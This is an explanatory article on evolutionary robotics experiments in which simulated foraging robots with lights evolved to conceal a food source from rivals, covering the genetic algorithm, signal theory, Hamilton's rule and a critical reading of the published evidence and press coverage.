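# Deception and Information Suppression in Evolved Robots and Artificial Life

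## How does artificial evolution work, and what are cues and signals?

Evolved robots have control programs produced by repeated selection and random mutation instead of by a programmer. Biologists use them, mostly in simulation, to study how animal behaviour might have arisen. *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) describes groups of ten simulated robots that searched an arena for food, each with a blue light that the others could see. A robot gained points for time spent at the food and lost points for time spent at a poison source. Using the light did not itself change the score. In the early generations the robots flashed at random, and as they got better at finding the food they gathered around it, so their lights revealed its location. Later generations mostly kept their lights off near the food,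 which helped conceal where they fed.

### One generation, step by step

Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, trace artificial evolution to Alan Turing. He suggested in the 1950s that machines able to learn would be too hard to design by hand, and that mutation and selective reproduction might produce them instead. The first experiments applying the method to robot behaviour came in the early 1990s.

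Artificial evolution means scoring a population of candidate controllers, copying the best with random changes, discarding the rest, and repeating the process. In the food-hiding experiment, the population was 1,000 robots, each with a genome of 264 bits. Every eight bits encoded a number between −1 and 1, giving the 33 weights of the robot's neural network. The network connected 11 inputs (from the camera, the floor sensors and a constant) directly to three outputs, two for the tracks that drove the robot and one for its light. Each output multiplied every input by a weight and added up the results. The light was on if its total was above zero and off otherwise.

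In the first generation every bit is random, so the robots move aimlessly and light up without any pattern. They forage in their groups for ten one-minute trials, and the computer adds up each robot's points. It keeps the genomes of the best 200 of the 1,000 robots and draws random pairs from them. Each pair has a 0.2 probability of crossover, in which the two genomes swap all bits beyond a random point and one of the two resulting genomes goes forward. Mutation then flips each bit with a probability of 0.01, which comes to two or three bits per genome. A thousand new genomes make up the next generation. Mitri and colleagues ran this process 20 times, each time for 500 generations from a new random population. Each run is called a replicate.

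Flipping one bit can change a robot's behavior, as an invented example shows. Suppose a robot's light output has only two inputs: a food sensor, which reads 1 on the food and 0 elsewhere, and the constant, which always reads −1. The constant's weight is −0.2, so it adds 0.2 to the total everywhere. The eight bits for the food sensor's weight are 11100000, the binary form of 224. With the 256 possible values spread evenly from −1 to 1, that decodes to about 0.76. The total is 0.96 on the food and 0.2 elsewhere, so the light is on everywhere. If a mutation flips the first bit, the string becomes 01100000, or 96, which decodes to about −0.25. The total on the food falls to −0.05, so the light goes out there but stays on elsewhere. If the mutation had flipped the last bit instead, the weight would have changed by less than 0.01 and the robot would have behaved as before.

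With 1,000 offspring and a mutation rate of 0.01, any given bit flips in about ten robots per generation. A change like the one in the example therefore appears repeatedly, and whether it spreads depends only on how many points its carriers collect.

Robots often evolve behavior that the scoring rule doesn't specify. Floreano and Keller describe small round robots scored on how efficiently they moved through a looping maze. The robots had six distance sensors on one side and two on the other, and the rule did not set a direction of travel. In every replicate, the best robots drove with the six-sensor side in front. They also drove at about half their top speed, because the sensors refreshed only every 300 milliseconds and faster robots hit the walls.

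### Cues, signals and reliability

A bird that finds a patch of seeds flies down and pecks. Other birds can see it, and those that join it eat better than those that do not. The pecking is a cue because it gives other birds useful information but did not evolve to inform them. The bird pecks because it is hungry. A signal is a behaviour that evolved because of its effect on receivers, whose response has also evolved. If the bird's descendants evolved to call when they found food because the call attracted other birds, and those birds had evolved to come, the call would be a signal.

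Thomas Scott-Phillips adapted an earlier definition by the biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper into a three-part test for signals, set out in *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*. The act must affect the behaviour of others, it must have evolved because of that effect, and it must work because the response has evolved too. The last part rules out a shove, which moves another animal whether or not that animal has evolved a response to shoving. The test does not require a signal to be true or the two parties to have the same interests.

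Cues can evolve. If the newcomers crowd the bird off its patch, a bird whose feeding reveals less will eat more, and selection begins to act on how the birds feed. Mitri and colleagues mention birds in a roost that try to hide a food source from the rest. Information suppression is a change that selection favours because it makes a cue or signal less informative to others.

To say how informative a light is, one needs a number. Mitri (2009), in *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*, her doctoral thesis, defines signal reliability as how well the light a robot sees predicts the direction of the food, on a scale from 0 to 1. The calculation splits the robot's all-round camera image into four quarters and ranks them by the amount of blue light, at every moment when there is any to see. It then counts how often the food lay in the brightest quarter, the second brightest, and so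 on. Writing p for each of these four proportions, the uncertainty that remains is the Shannon entropy

H = −Σ p ln p

and reliability is

R = (H_max − H) / H_max

where H_max = ln 4, about 1.39, is the entropy when the food is equally likely to be in any of the four. Say the food lies in the brightest quarter 70% of the time and in each of the others 10% of the time. Then H is 0.94 and R is only 0.32, so the scale is a strict one. A light that was always faintest in the direction of the food would score a full 1. That is reasonable, since a robot could find the food just as well by steering away from the brightness.

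### Why signalling is hard to start

Suppose no bird has ever called when it found food. A mutant that calls gains nothing because no other bird reacts, and a mutant that would react to calls gains nothing because there are no calls to hear. Cambier, Miletitch and colleagues (2020) make the same point about robots in *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics*: signalling without a response, or responsiveness without a signal, is neutral or harmful, and selection easily removes it.

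In *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication*, Blythe and Scott-Phillips (2014) tested how serious the problem is. Their simulated agents lived on a grid with food at random places, and each agent had a light. Four heritable numbers determined how much an agent moved, whether it moved towards lights, how often it used its own light, and whether it used it when on food. An agent could see only the lights of agents with the same four numbers, which removed any advantage in misleading others. When all four numbers started at zero, communication never emerged in 500 runs of 1,000 generations, although it would have benefited the agents.

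It did emerge when the researchers built in one half, using agents that already lit up on food or agents that already moved towards lights. Starting with the lighting worked better because the agents then had to evolve movement, and moving around helps an agent find more food even when there are no lights to follow. Once the researchers compensated for this, the difference between the two starting points disappeared.

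With a cue, the behavior already exists, and only the response to it has to evolve. A bird pecks at food to eat, so another bird that evolves to approach pecking birds benefits at once. When such followers are common, pecking has consequences for the bird that does it, and selection can reshape the behavior. Mitri gives the example of a parent bird. Predators attack injured birds, so a parent that acts injured can draw a predator away from its young, and the cue of weakness becomes a false signal.

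In *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication*, Bernard, Wischmann and colleagues (2023) measured how much a cue speeds up the evolution of communication. A sender and a receiver moved around a ring with a nest and five feeding sites, only one of which held food. Only the sender could detect the food, and the receiver could pick up its signal only while both were in the nest. Receivers came to use when the sender got back to the nest and how long it stayed there, both of which already depended on how far away the food was. The researchers had expected the strength of the signal to carry this information. When they removed the timing cue by forcing senders to move at a fixed speed, receivers did come to use signal strength, but populations needed on average 42 times as many generations to do better than they could without communicating. Because sender and receiver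 shared a score, the experiment is evidence about partners, not rivals.

### Fitness valleys and gradient training

Receivers that used signal strength did better, spending 51% of the scored time at the food, against 47% for those that used timing. Yet none of the 40 populations that had started with timing switched to signal strength in 25,000 generations. Bernard and colleagues think the likely reason is a fitness valley, a range of intermediate forms that do worse than the forms on either side. If a sender had changed its code before its receiver changed, the receiver would have ended up at the wrong site, and the pair would have scored worse than its neighbours.

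Artificial evolution adjusts a network through mutation and selection, and it requires only a score at the end. Gradient training, the method behind today's language models, adjusts a network's weights in small steps in the direction that most improves a measured objective. This requires calculating how the objective changes with each weight.

### Relatedness and the level of selection

Crowding gives a feeding robot a reason to do better in the dark. It does not follow that lights near food must always disappear, because a gene can also spread through the benefits it brings to other carriers of the same gene. The biologist William Hamilton stated the condition in 1964. A behaviour that costs its performer c and gives others a benefit b spreads when

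rb > c

where r is relatedness. In the robot experiments r is the probability that a signal's receiver is a clone of its sender. In a group of identical robots it is 1. In a group of eight with seven clones and one outsider it is 0.75: a randomly chosen sender is one of the seven with probability 7/8, and six of its seven possible receivers are then its clones. In a group drawn at random r is 0, even late in evolution when the whole population has become rather similar. What counts is whether group mates are more alike than robots from different groups.

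Suppose a robot that lights up at the food loses 2 points to crowding, while the other robots in its group gain 6 points in total. Lighting up spreads if rb, the robots' relatedness (r) multiplied by the others' total gain (b), exceeds the 2 points lost, which requires r to be above 1/3. It therefore spreads among clones, where rb is 6, and dies out among unrelated robots, where rb is 0.

Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, tested the rule with simulated robots that could either keep a food item, for c points, or share it, which gave b points to the seven others in the group. They combined five values of r with five ratios of c to b and evolved 20 populations for each combination. Sharing became common wherever r was greater than c/b and rare wherever it was smaller. Where the two were equal, sharing stayed on average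 near its starting level of 50% and varied considerably between populations, as one would expect from chance.

The rule usually comes with the assumption that genes have small and independent effects. It held in these networks even though a single moderate mutation changed performance by more than a quarter in at least 40% of cases, which strengthens the evidence for it. However, the researchers had set the costs and benefits to add together, and in nature they often do not.

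Evolution also depends on the level of selection, which is whether robots are selected to reproduce individually or as groups. Under individual selection, the computer takes the best 200 of the 1,000 robots, whatever group they were in. Under group selection, it takes every robot from the best 20 of the 100 groups, so a robot that loses points by drawing others to the food can still leave offspring if its group does well. The robots that went dark at the food were unrelated to their group mates and selected individually, so nothing made up for the points a robot lost by revealing the food.

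### Why researchers use simulated robots

Mitri points out that signals leave no fossils, so biologists can study only the communication systems that exist now. Highly social animals also have long generations and are hard to breed in a laboratory. A biologist in the field can usually count how often an animal signals but has much more trouble finding out what the receiver perceived. With a robot, the experimenter can read the sensory input directly, and the reliability score depends on that input.

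Maynard Smith argued more broadly that anyone who wants general laws of evolution has to study artificial systems, because biologists have only one natural evolving system to study and cannot wait for interstellar flight to provide another. Winfield (2024) quotes this argument with approval in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, but his own view is more reserved. He thinks evolved robots are valuable for testing hypotheses and generating new ones, but are seriously limited in addressing the deepest questions in evolution.

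Researchers simulate the robots because physical trials would take too long. In each generation, 100 groups each complete ten one-minute trials. With a single real arena, 500 generations would take about 347 days of continuous running, and 20 replicates would take about 19 years. The Lausanne simulator models the physics of an existing robot, and when the researchers loaded evolved genomes into the real robots, they behaved as they had in simulation.

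Mitri argues that a much simpler model, with a variable for "signal" and no bodies, would probably have missed the interesting part. The cue in the food-hiding experiment arose, without anyone designing it, from robots with lights crowding around one spot in view of each other's cameras. Those features were in the simulation only because the real robots had them. She also concedes that a surprising result may be an artefact of the robots, with no counterpart in nature. For instance, the arena had only one food source. She suggests that with several, robots might do best by heading for moderately bright places, where there is food but not yet a crowd, and it is unclear how that would affect the signals.

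## What happened when foraging robots could signal?

The food-hiding experiment of 2009 grew out of an odd result in an earlier one. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) studied when robots would evolve to reveal the location of food, given that doing so attracts other robots. They gave the robots lights, bred them in four different ways, and compared each result with robots whose lights did not work. The lights helped in three cases but did slight harm in the fourth, where unrelated robots competed individually. There, the robots kept approaching one another's lights, even though the lights were mostly lit away from the food.

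### The arena

The arena was a square, 3 metres on each side, with a food source 1 metre from one corner and a poison source 1 metre from the opposite corner. Both glowed red and were visible from anywhere in the arena, but they looked the same from a distance. The food sat on a disc of grey paper 25 cm in radius, and the poison on a black one. Infrared sensors on a robot's underside could tell grey from black once the robot had driven onto the paper. The two discs together covered less than 5% of the floor.

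The simulator placed ten robots at random at the start of each trial, which lasted one minute, or 1,200 cycles of 50 milliseconds. In each cycle, every robot read its sensors and updated its tracks and its light. A robot gained a point for each cycle it spent on the grey paper and lost a point for each cycle on the black paper.

Without help, a robot has to pick one of the two red glows, drive there and find out whether it is the food. A blue light that reliably marked either source would spare it the wrong trip. Blue light at the food also helps because robots feeding there block the red glow from view, while their own lights remain visible.

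Revealing the food could harm a robot because space was limited. Only eight of the ten robots could feed at once, and they sometimes pushed each other away. If all ten arrived and took equal turns, each could feed for at most 80% of the time. Eight or fewer could all fit, so the space limit alone didn't make the first few arrivals harmful to a feeding robot. Individual selection compared each robot with all 999 others, so a robot's light hurt its chances mainly by drawing rivals who could take its place at the food, and only slightly by helping nine of them to feed.

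### The controller

The controller was a one-layer network like that of the 2009 experiment. The 2007 article lists ten inputs. Two came from the floor sensors, one for food and one for poison. Each jumped to 1 when the robot touched the paper. After the robot left, the value shrank by 5% per cycle, to about a third after one second and below 0.05 after three. This fading trace was the robot's only memory. The other eight inputs came from the all-round camera and gave the average amounts of red and of blue in each quarter of the image, on a scale from 0 to 1.

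The weighted total for each output passed through the function tanh, which converts any number to a value between −1 and 1. For each track, the sign of this value set the direction and its size set the speed.

Two weights can be enough to turn a robot towards a light, as an invented example shows. Suppose the quarter of the image on the robot's left has a blue value of 0.5 and all other inputs are zero. If the weight from that input is 0.8 to the right track and −0.4 to the left track, the totals are 0.4 and −0.2, which tanh converts to about 0.38 and −0.20. The right track runs forwards and the left track backwards, so the robot turns left, towards the light. If the signs of both weights were reversed, it would turn away.

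Ten of the 30 weights controlled the light, and the other 20 controlled the tracks. A mutation could therefore change when a robot lit up without changing how it responded to other robots' lights, or vice versa.

The published descriptions of this controller differ. Mitri's thesis and the 2009 paper by Mitri and colleagues list an eleventh input, the constant, which accounts for their 33 weights and 264 bits. The 2007 article and the preprint by Floreano and colleagues both give 30 weights and 240 bits, so a printing error in one version cannot be the reason. The crossover probability also differs, at 0.05 in the article and 0.2 in the thesis. Yet the thesis chapter reports the same results as the article, often to the last decimal, which suggests that both describe the same runs. None of these texts explains the discrepancy.

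The constant input lets a robot act even when it senses nothing. Without it, such a robot would stand still with its light off. Robots would rarely have sensed nothing, because the red sources were visible from everywhere in the arena, so the main results probably do not depend on whether the input was included. Anyone repeating the experiment exactly would still have to guess whether to include it.

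### Four ways to breed a group

The researchers varied which robots shared a group (a "colony" in the article) and whether they chose the 200 parents of the next generation from the best individuals or the best groups.

To make unrelated groups (r = 0), the computer drew 1,000 pairs from these parents, produced one new genome from each pair and randomly assigned the new robots to 100 groups of ten. To make groups of clones (r = 1), it drew 100 pairs and gave each new genome to all ten robots in a group.

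Combining the two choices gives four treatments, each with 20 replicates of 500 generations. For each treatment, the researchers also evolved 20 control populations whose blue lights never worked, making 160 populations in all. Because the controls evolved without working lights from the first generation, the comparison measures the effect of being able to signal throughout evolution. This may differ from what a robot would lose if its light were switched off at the end.

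Ten robots with the same genome score differently only because of luck, such as where they start. Individual selection among clones is therefore a noisier way of picking the best genomes, and a robot that wins a place from its clone gains nothing for its genes. Under group selection among unrelated robots, a robot's reproduction also depends on how well its nine companions forage, so a poor forager can reproduce and a good one can fail.

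The control populations support this. In every treatment more than half the robots found the food within 30 seconds, but clones under group selection did best and unrelated robots under group selection did worst. Floreano and colleagues attribute the variation to differences in how efficiently selection worked. *Evolving Robotspeak*, Zimmer's 2007 article for National Geographic, gives approximate scores of 200 points for clones under group selection, 170 for clones selected individually, 160 for unrelated robots selected individually and 120 for unrelated robots under group selection. Zimmer attributes the difference between 160 and 170 partly to politeness among relatives at the crowded food source. The researchers' own test gives this little support, because the two treatments with individual selection did not differ significantly (p = 0.39).

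### What the lights were worth

The table lists Zimmer's rounded control scores alongside the change in performance Mitri reports when the lights worked. Her percentages compare averages over the last 50 generations, and all four differences are statistically significant (p < 0.01).

| Group members | Selection | Score without lights | Change with lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones (r = 1) | Best groups | about 200 | +14.1% |
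| Clones (r = 1) | Best individuals | about 170 | +16.7% |
| Unrelated (r = 0) | Best groups | about 120 | +7.1% |
| Unrelated (r = 0) | Best individuals | about 160 | −4.7% |

Evidence outside the thesis diagram supports two of these figures. Zimmer also gives 14% for clones under group selection, and the text of both the article and the thesis identifies unrelated, individually selected robots as the only ones that did worse. Only the order of the bars in Mitri's figure shows which of the two middle treatments had 16.7% and which had 7.1%. Zimmer writes that lights gave a smaller boost in both of these treatments than in the first. If the thesis is correct, that is wrong, because one of the two had a 16.7% boost in either order.

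The scale of the scores is unclear. One set of populations averages 259.6 points in the article and 0.43 of the maximum in the thesis, which implies a maximum of about 600 points, but a trial of 1,200 cycles should allow 1,200. The percentages are the same on either scale.

In the three treatments that gained, the robots evolved to light up mainly at the food or mainly at the poison, and mostly to respond in the way that suited their population's signaling habit. The gains follow the pattern that Hamilton's rule predicts. Clones gained under both kinds of selection, by about 28 points in each case when converted with Zimmer's scores. Unrelated robots under group selection gained only about 9 points. Their group's success could make up for the food they lost by sharing, but a genome that made a robot signal well controlled only a tenth of the group that the computer was judging.

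In the fourth treatment, working lights lowered the robots' scores by only 4.7%, from 160 points to roughly 152. Individual selection still produced good foragers, and they scored higher than the unrelated robots under group selection, which scored roughly 129. Zimmer overstates the loss when he says the robots in the fourth treatment "ended up performing disastrously".

Mitri later investigated the cause of the loss, using the last ten generations of runs with the same form of selection. She measured how strongly each robot approached or avoided blue light, on a scale from −1 to 1. The 97.7% of robots with responses between −0.29 and 0.37 did not score significantly below the best level, which was 0.29 of the maximum. The other 2.3%, whose responses were more extreme, averaged only 0.01. She concludes that these few robots account for the lower overall performance.

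That seems to explain only part of the loss. If 2.3% of robots score almost nothing and the others do as well as robots without lights, the average falls by a little over 2%, or about half the observed loss. The remainder presumably comes from differences among the majority that were too small for the test to detect. An extreme response to blue would have been harmless in a control population, where every blue input was zero and the weights on those inputs had no effect. In a population with lights, a bad mutation in those weights could ruin a robot's foraging.

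### Attracted to the wrong lights

Floreano and colleagues used two scores, defined in the article's supplement, to describe a population's behaviour. The first is the share of time a robot's light is on at the food minus the share of time it is on at the poison. A robot that lights up only at the food scores 1, and one that lights up only at the poison scores −1. For the second, they placed a robot 50 cm from a stationary one with its blue light on and checked after ten cycles (half a second) whether the tested robot had moved closer or further away. They averaged four tests per robot, so 1 means it always approached and −1 means it always retreated.

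In all 20 replicates of the losing treatment, the robots tended to emit blue light far from the food. Robots in such a population should do best to ignore or avoid the light, since approaching it would tend to lead them away from the food. Yet in 17 of the 20 replicates, the robots were on average attracted to it. If attraction and avoidance had been equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 400 experiments.

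The researchers conjectured that the attraction to blue light evolved first, while the robots still flashed at random. The crowd at the food would have made it the bluest part of the arena, so selection would have favoured robots that approached blue light. Once most robots did so, a robot could keep others from crowding the food by lighting up elsewhere, which the article calls "a deceptive strategy for decreasing competition near the food". On this account, the attraction was left over from a time when blue light was a good guide to food.

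In a separate set of runs, for which the article gives no data, the researchers forced the robots to light up at random, and the robots evolved to approach blue light. This supports the first half of their explanation, that a crowd of randomly flashing robots is enough to make light attractive. In the main experiment, attraction to blue light declined significantly over the last 200 generations (p < 0.05). The decline fits the idea that selection was slowly removing an outdated habit, but it does little to explain how the habit began or why so much of it remained after 500 generations. Mitri and colleagues took up both questions in the 2009 experiment.

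The lighting score also compares only the food with the poison, ignoring the rest of the arena, where robots without food spend much of their time. A robot that keeps its light on everywhere except at the food scores −1, the same as a robot that lights up only at the poison, so the score doesn't distinguish turning the light off at the food from turning it on at the poison. It also doesn't show whether lighting up far from the food spread because it drew other robots away, as conjectured, or persisted because selection against it was weaker.

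### Press accounts and physical robots

Some press reports described the experiment incorrectly. According to MIT Technology Review's *Robots Evolve to Deceive* (2007), robots helped their own clan, and when "outsiders with different genomes" arrived, clan members flashed far from the food to lead them away. In fact, no outsiders joined any group. Each group consisted of either ten clones or ten robots that the computer had put together at random, and lighting up away from the food was typical of the random groups. The robots also could not tell friend from stranger, because all blue lights looked alike to the camera. Abrams's *80. Robots Evolve And Learn How to Lie* says that food recharged the robots' batteries and poison drained them, but food and poison changed only a score.

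The populations evolved in simulation, and the researchers transferred the result to real robots afterwards. *Robots provide clues to evolution of communication*, a summary from CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, describes this order correctly, but the same Technology Review article gives the impression that physical robots evolved.

The real robot, the s-bot, was 6 cm in radius and had a translucent ring for the blue light. Floreano and colleagues devote one sentence of their results to the match between real and simulated behaviour and refer to a film. Mitri's thesis adds no measurements. Zimmer describes the film as showing six robots finding a meal and links to it while discussing the clones under group selection.

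The test does show that a network this simple, with weights evolved entirely in software, could steer a real robot to a real light. Controllers evolved in simulation can come to rely on quirks of the simulator, such as a track that never slips or a camera without noise, and then fail in real robots. These controllers evidently did not depend on such quirks to find food.

But the researchers published no scores for the real robots, no number of trials and no comparison with robots whose lights were off, so the test cannot confirm any of the percentages in the table. In the simulation, ten robots competed for eight places around the food. The six real robots would all fit, so there was no shortage of space to make revealing the food a disadvantage. The film therefore supports the simulation's physics much more than its results about competition, and the evidence that unrelated robots lit up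 away from the food comes only from simulation.

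## How did competing robots come to hide the food?

In the 2007 experiment by Floreano and colleagues, unrelated robots that competed individually lit up mostly away from the food, yet they still approached each other's lights. One possible explanation was that a crowd of randomly flashing robots had first made the lights attractive. To test this, Mitri and colleagues evolved unrelated robots under individual selection in the same arena, once with lights that genes could not influence and once with lights that could evolve.

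### How a crowd became a cue

In the first experiment, each robot's light came on with a probability of 0.5 in every 50-millisecond cycle, wherever the robot was. Evolution could change only how the robots moved.

In every generation after the second, blue light was significantly more concentrated at the food than in the rest of the arena. Concentration here means the amount of light in an area divided by the area's share of the floor. If four of the ten robots are feeding and the other six are elsewhere, then on average two lights are on at the food and three elsewhere. The food disc takes up only 2.4% of the floor, so light is about 27 times as concentrated there as in the rest of the arena.

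A robot that turned towards blue light would now tend to reach the food sooner, and after generation 9 the robots were significantly attracted to the light. Their average score from then until generation 500 was 0.2 on the same test used in 2007. The score is the number of approaches minus the number of retreats, divided by the number of tests, so it ranges from −1 (always retreating) to 1 (always approaching). Sideways movements counted as neither, so a robot could score 0.2 in ten tests with six approaches and four retreats, or with two approaches and eight sideways movements.

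The light in this experiment was a cue in the strict sense, because no gene controlled it and so it could not have evolved to inform other robots.

### Measuring the information

Mitri and colleagues devised an information index, I, to track how much the lights revealed. It uses the same formula as signal reliability but includes the moments when a robot sees no blue light, which reliability leaves out.

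Suppose the food lies in the brightest quarter of a robot's camera image 50% of the time, and in the other three quarters 25%, 15% and 10% of the time. The four terms of the entropy, −Σ p ln p, are 0.347, 0.347, 0.285 and 0.230, which add up to 1.21. The maximum is 1.39, so I = (1.39 − 1.21) / 1.39, or about 0.13. Even with I this low, a robot that always headed for the brightest quarter would go roughly the right way half the time, compared with a quarter of the time if it guessed.

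Including the moments when a robot's light is off can change the score considerably. In Mitri's thesis, one set of clone populations scores 0.36 for reliability, which excludes those moments, but only 0.16 for information, which includes them. The information index is better for studying hiding because a robot can hide the food by switching off its light.

### When the lights could evolve

In the second experiment, each robot's genome controlled its light. For the first three generations, the robots lit up about half the time in all parts of the arena, as expected from random genomes. They soon got better at finding the food, more of them gathered there, and the information index peaked at 0.12 in generation 16, close to the value in the worked example above.

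By then, a robot that lit up at the food was at a disadvantage, because its light drew more rivals into the crowd. A mutation that kept the light off there would let a robot feed with slightly less disturbance, which would slightly raise its score and its chance of passing on its genome.

The information index fell almost continuously from generation 16 to generation 46. After generation 22 it was significantly lower than in the experiment with random lights. After generation 52 the robots were significantly less likely to light up near the food than near the poison, and in all but one generation they were also less likely to do so than in the rest of the arena.

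The robots' attraction to blue light kept rising until generation 36, 20 generations after the information in their lights had peaked, presumably because approaching lights still helped a robot find food, though less than before. The attraction then declined until about generation 200. It averaged 0.06 over generations 36 to 500, less than a third of the level in the experiment with random lights.

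The attraction was weak but consistent. Mitri and colleagues report a sign test with P below 0.001 for each of those generations, which means at least 18 of the 20 populations were attracted to the light each time.

Because so many robots crowded around the food, robots could light up mostly away from it and still have reason to approach lights. In the last ten generations, robots near the food had their lights on about 12% of the time. The reported concentration of robots near the food was 0.83. If this is calculated in the same way as the concentration of light, robots were about five times as dense at the food as at the poison and elsewhere combined. The food would then remain the bluest part of the arena even if robots in the other areas had their lights on more than half the time.

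### Did it matter that other robots could see the lights?

The order of events fits the idea that robots came to dim their lights at the food because their rivals were watching. But evolved networks can acquire behaviors for other reasons. For instance, a weight that dims the light there might spread because it sits next to a useful steering weight on the genome.

*Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, a 2011 follow-up by Mitri, Floreano and Keller, provides a better test. It compared normal robots with robots that were blind to blue light. The blind robots' lights could evolve but could not affect any robot's behaviour. There were 30 populations of each kind at every level of relatedness. Each group had eight robots, with room for six at the food.

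Among unrelated robots, the lights of the sighted populations were significantly less reliable than those of the blind ones (p < 0.001). The blind robots' lights still provided some information about the food because nothing selected against it. Sighted robots also foraged significantly worse than blind ones. Since the two treatments differed only in whether robots could see the lights, this comparison is stronger evidence than the order of events in the 2009 experiment. It also shows that the robots did more than switch off their lights. The lights that remained on had become a poorer guide to the food, since reliability counts only moments when some light is visible.

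A lower rate of signalling at the food would not have been enough to show that the robots were hiding it. Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, evolved pairs of simulated robots that had the same genome and a shared score, so neither could gain by hiding food from the other. In one of three runs, the best pair still signalled less at the food, 82.5% of the time compared with 99.8% when away from it. The signal helped each robot steer towards its partner. The pair spent 60% of the time at the food, but only 20% when the signals appeared to come from random directions.

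Robots can also stop signalling because their partners don't need the information. When Montes-Gonzalez gave the pair a compass pointing to the food, signalling declined to zero by generation 90, although the two robots still shared a score. This result and the beacon result each come from a single run, and the beacon result concerns only the best pair, so they don't show how often such things happen. They do show why the amount of light at the food is a poor measure of concealment. The case for concealment in the Lausanne robots depends mainly on what reached the other robots' cameras and on the comparison with blind robots.

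### Why some light remained

Robots that lit up at the food lost points, but 500 generations of selection did not completely remove the behavior. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to a feedback between the lights and the robots' response to them. When lights reveal the food well, robots follow them closely, and a robot that lights up while feeding soon attracts rivals. As more robots stop lighting up at the food, lights become a poorer guide and robots follow them less. A robot that still lights up there then attracts few rivals and loses few points, so selection hardly acts against it.

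Mutation keeps producing robots that light up at the food. The population settles where selection removes these robots as fast as mutation adds them, which is called mutation-selection balance. If lighting up at the food became more common again, robots would gain more by following lights, and selection against lighting up there would strengthen.

A simplified model illustrates how much difference the feedback can make. Let q be the share of robots that light up at the food, u the share of offspring that mutation turns into such robots in each generation, and s the fraction of their offspring that they lose by lighting up. When q is small, the two processes balance when u = sq, so

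q = u / s

With u = 0.01 and s = 0.5, only 2% of robots light up at the food. Now suppose that the loss shrinks as lights become rarer, so that s = kq. The balance becomes u = kq², which gives

q = √(u / k)

With u = 0.01 and k = 0.5, about 14% of robots light up at the food, seven times as many. The numbers are invented, but in general a trait can remain fairly common if it does less harm the rarer it becomes.

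Mitri told Zyga (2009), in *Robots Reveal Insights into Evolution*, that evolution does not necessarily reach "optimal" solutions, which here would mean giving away no information. Mitri's thesis adds that a model that only calculated a signaller's best strategy would have predicted no signalling.

The argument holds only if producing light did not directly lower a robot's score. If it had, selection against lighting up would have continued even after every other robot had stopped responding.

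### How good is the evidence for the feedback?

If this feedback occurs, selection against light at the food should be strongest when robots are most attracted to light. To test this, Mitri and colleagues measured selection pressure in each population and generation as the rank correlation between how often each of the 1,000 robots lit up near the food and how well it scored. They then compared this pressure with the robots' average attraction to light over the 500 generations.

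Changes in attraction and selection pressure were positively correlated, as predicted, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in just 11 of the 20 populations. With a correlation of that size, changes in attraction account for less than 2% of the variation in selection pressure.

Some of this weakness comes from the measurement. The published graph of selection pressure has a scale marked from −0.05 to 0.05, and with 1,000 robots, chance alone typically shifts a rank correlation by about 0.03. The noise in a single generation is therefore nearly as large as the selection pressure, so even a close link between that pressure and attraction would look weak.

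Other features of the method bias the result toward the hypothesis. Successive generations resemble each other, so 500 generations provide far fewer than 500 independent observations, and an ordinary significance test would produce too many significant results. The measured pressure would also tend to fall as more robots stopped flashing, even if each flash still lowered a robot's score by as much as before, because lighting would vary less and so correlate less with the scores. The result is compatible with the feedback but is weak evidence for it.

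If mutation keeps restoring the lights, lowering the mutation rate should reduce them. To test this, the researchers ran populations with mutation and crossover rates 100 times lower than usual from generation 250 to generation 500. They waited until generation 250 because populations with such low rates from the start lacked the diversity to evolve good foraging.

The article and the thesis both report a 100-fold reduction in the mutation rate for this test, but they give different absolute rates. The article gives 0.001 per locus instead of 0.1, and the thesis gives 0.0001 instead of 0.01. The article's methods section, however, gives the normal rate as 0.01 per bit. The figures would roughly agree if "locus" meant an eight-bit gene in the article and a single bit in the thesis, since an eight-bit gene changes about 8% of the time when each bit flips with probability 0.01.

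| Last ten generations | Normal mutation | 100-fold lower mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time lit near the food (mean ± standard deviation) | 0.12 ± 0.1 | 0.08 ± 0.24 |
| Concentration of robots near the food | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Information index | | no significant difference (P = 0.48) |
| Attraction to blue light | | no significant difference (P = 0.36) |

Lighting near the food fell by a third, which was statistically significant. A fall is consistent with mutation-selection balance, but the simplified model above would suggest a much larger one. In that model, a 100-fold drop in mutation reduces lighting 100-fold without the feedback and tenfold with it.

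The information index did not fall detectably. Mitri and colleagues explain that robots with fewer harmful mutations foraged better, so the crowd at the food became denser and made up for the dimmer lights. The numbers are consistent with this if concentration has the meaning suggested earlier. An increase from 0.83 to 0.91 would then mean that robots went from being about five times as dense at the food as in the other areas combined to about ten times as dense. A crowd twice as dense, with each robot emitting two-thirds as much light, would produce more light in total than before.

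The averages may be misleading, judging by the standard deviations, which according to the methods section describe the spread among the 20 populations. For 20 shares with an average of 0.08, a standard deviation of 0.24 is close to the largest possible. Eighteen populations that never lit up near the food and two that did so 80% of the time would produce almost exactly these figures. Most populations may therefore have nearly stopped lighting up near the food, while one or two continued, perhaps because the mutations that would have turned their lights off had become very rare.

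If so, mutation had a much larger effect on a typical population than the drop from 0.12 to 0.08 implies. But the denser crowd would then poorly explain the unchanged information, since a crowd without lights doesn't make the food bluer. The crowd could still make the food stand out as a dark patch. The information index would register that, but robots attracted to light would not benefit. Results for the individual populations would settle this.

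The populations may also not have finished changing. The 2009 article describes the information as stable after about 50 to 100 generations. In the 2007 experiment, however, attraction to blue light was still declining significantly over the last 200 of the 500 generations. Longer runs might have ended with less attraction and perhaps less light at the food.

There is good evidence that selection suppressed the information, but much weaker evidence about why the suppression was incomplete. The feedback explanation is plausible given how the experiment worked, but nobody tested it directly, for example by fixing the robots' attraction to light at a high level and checking whether they then stopped emitting light at the food entirely.

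### Variation among the robots

Individual robots varied widely around the 12% average. Mitri and colleagues examined all 200,000 robots from the last ten generations of the 20 populations. Of these, 61.5% never lit up near the food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time. This small group accounted for at least two-fifths of the average lighting rate.

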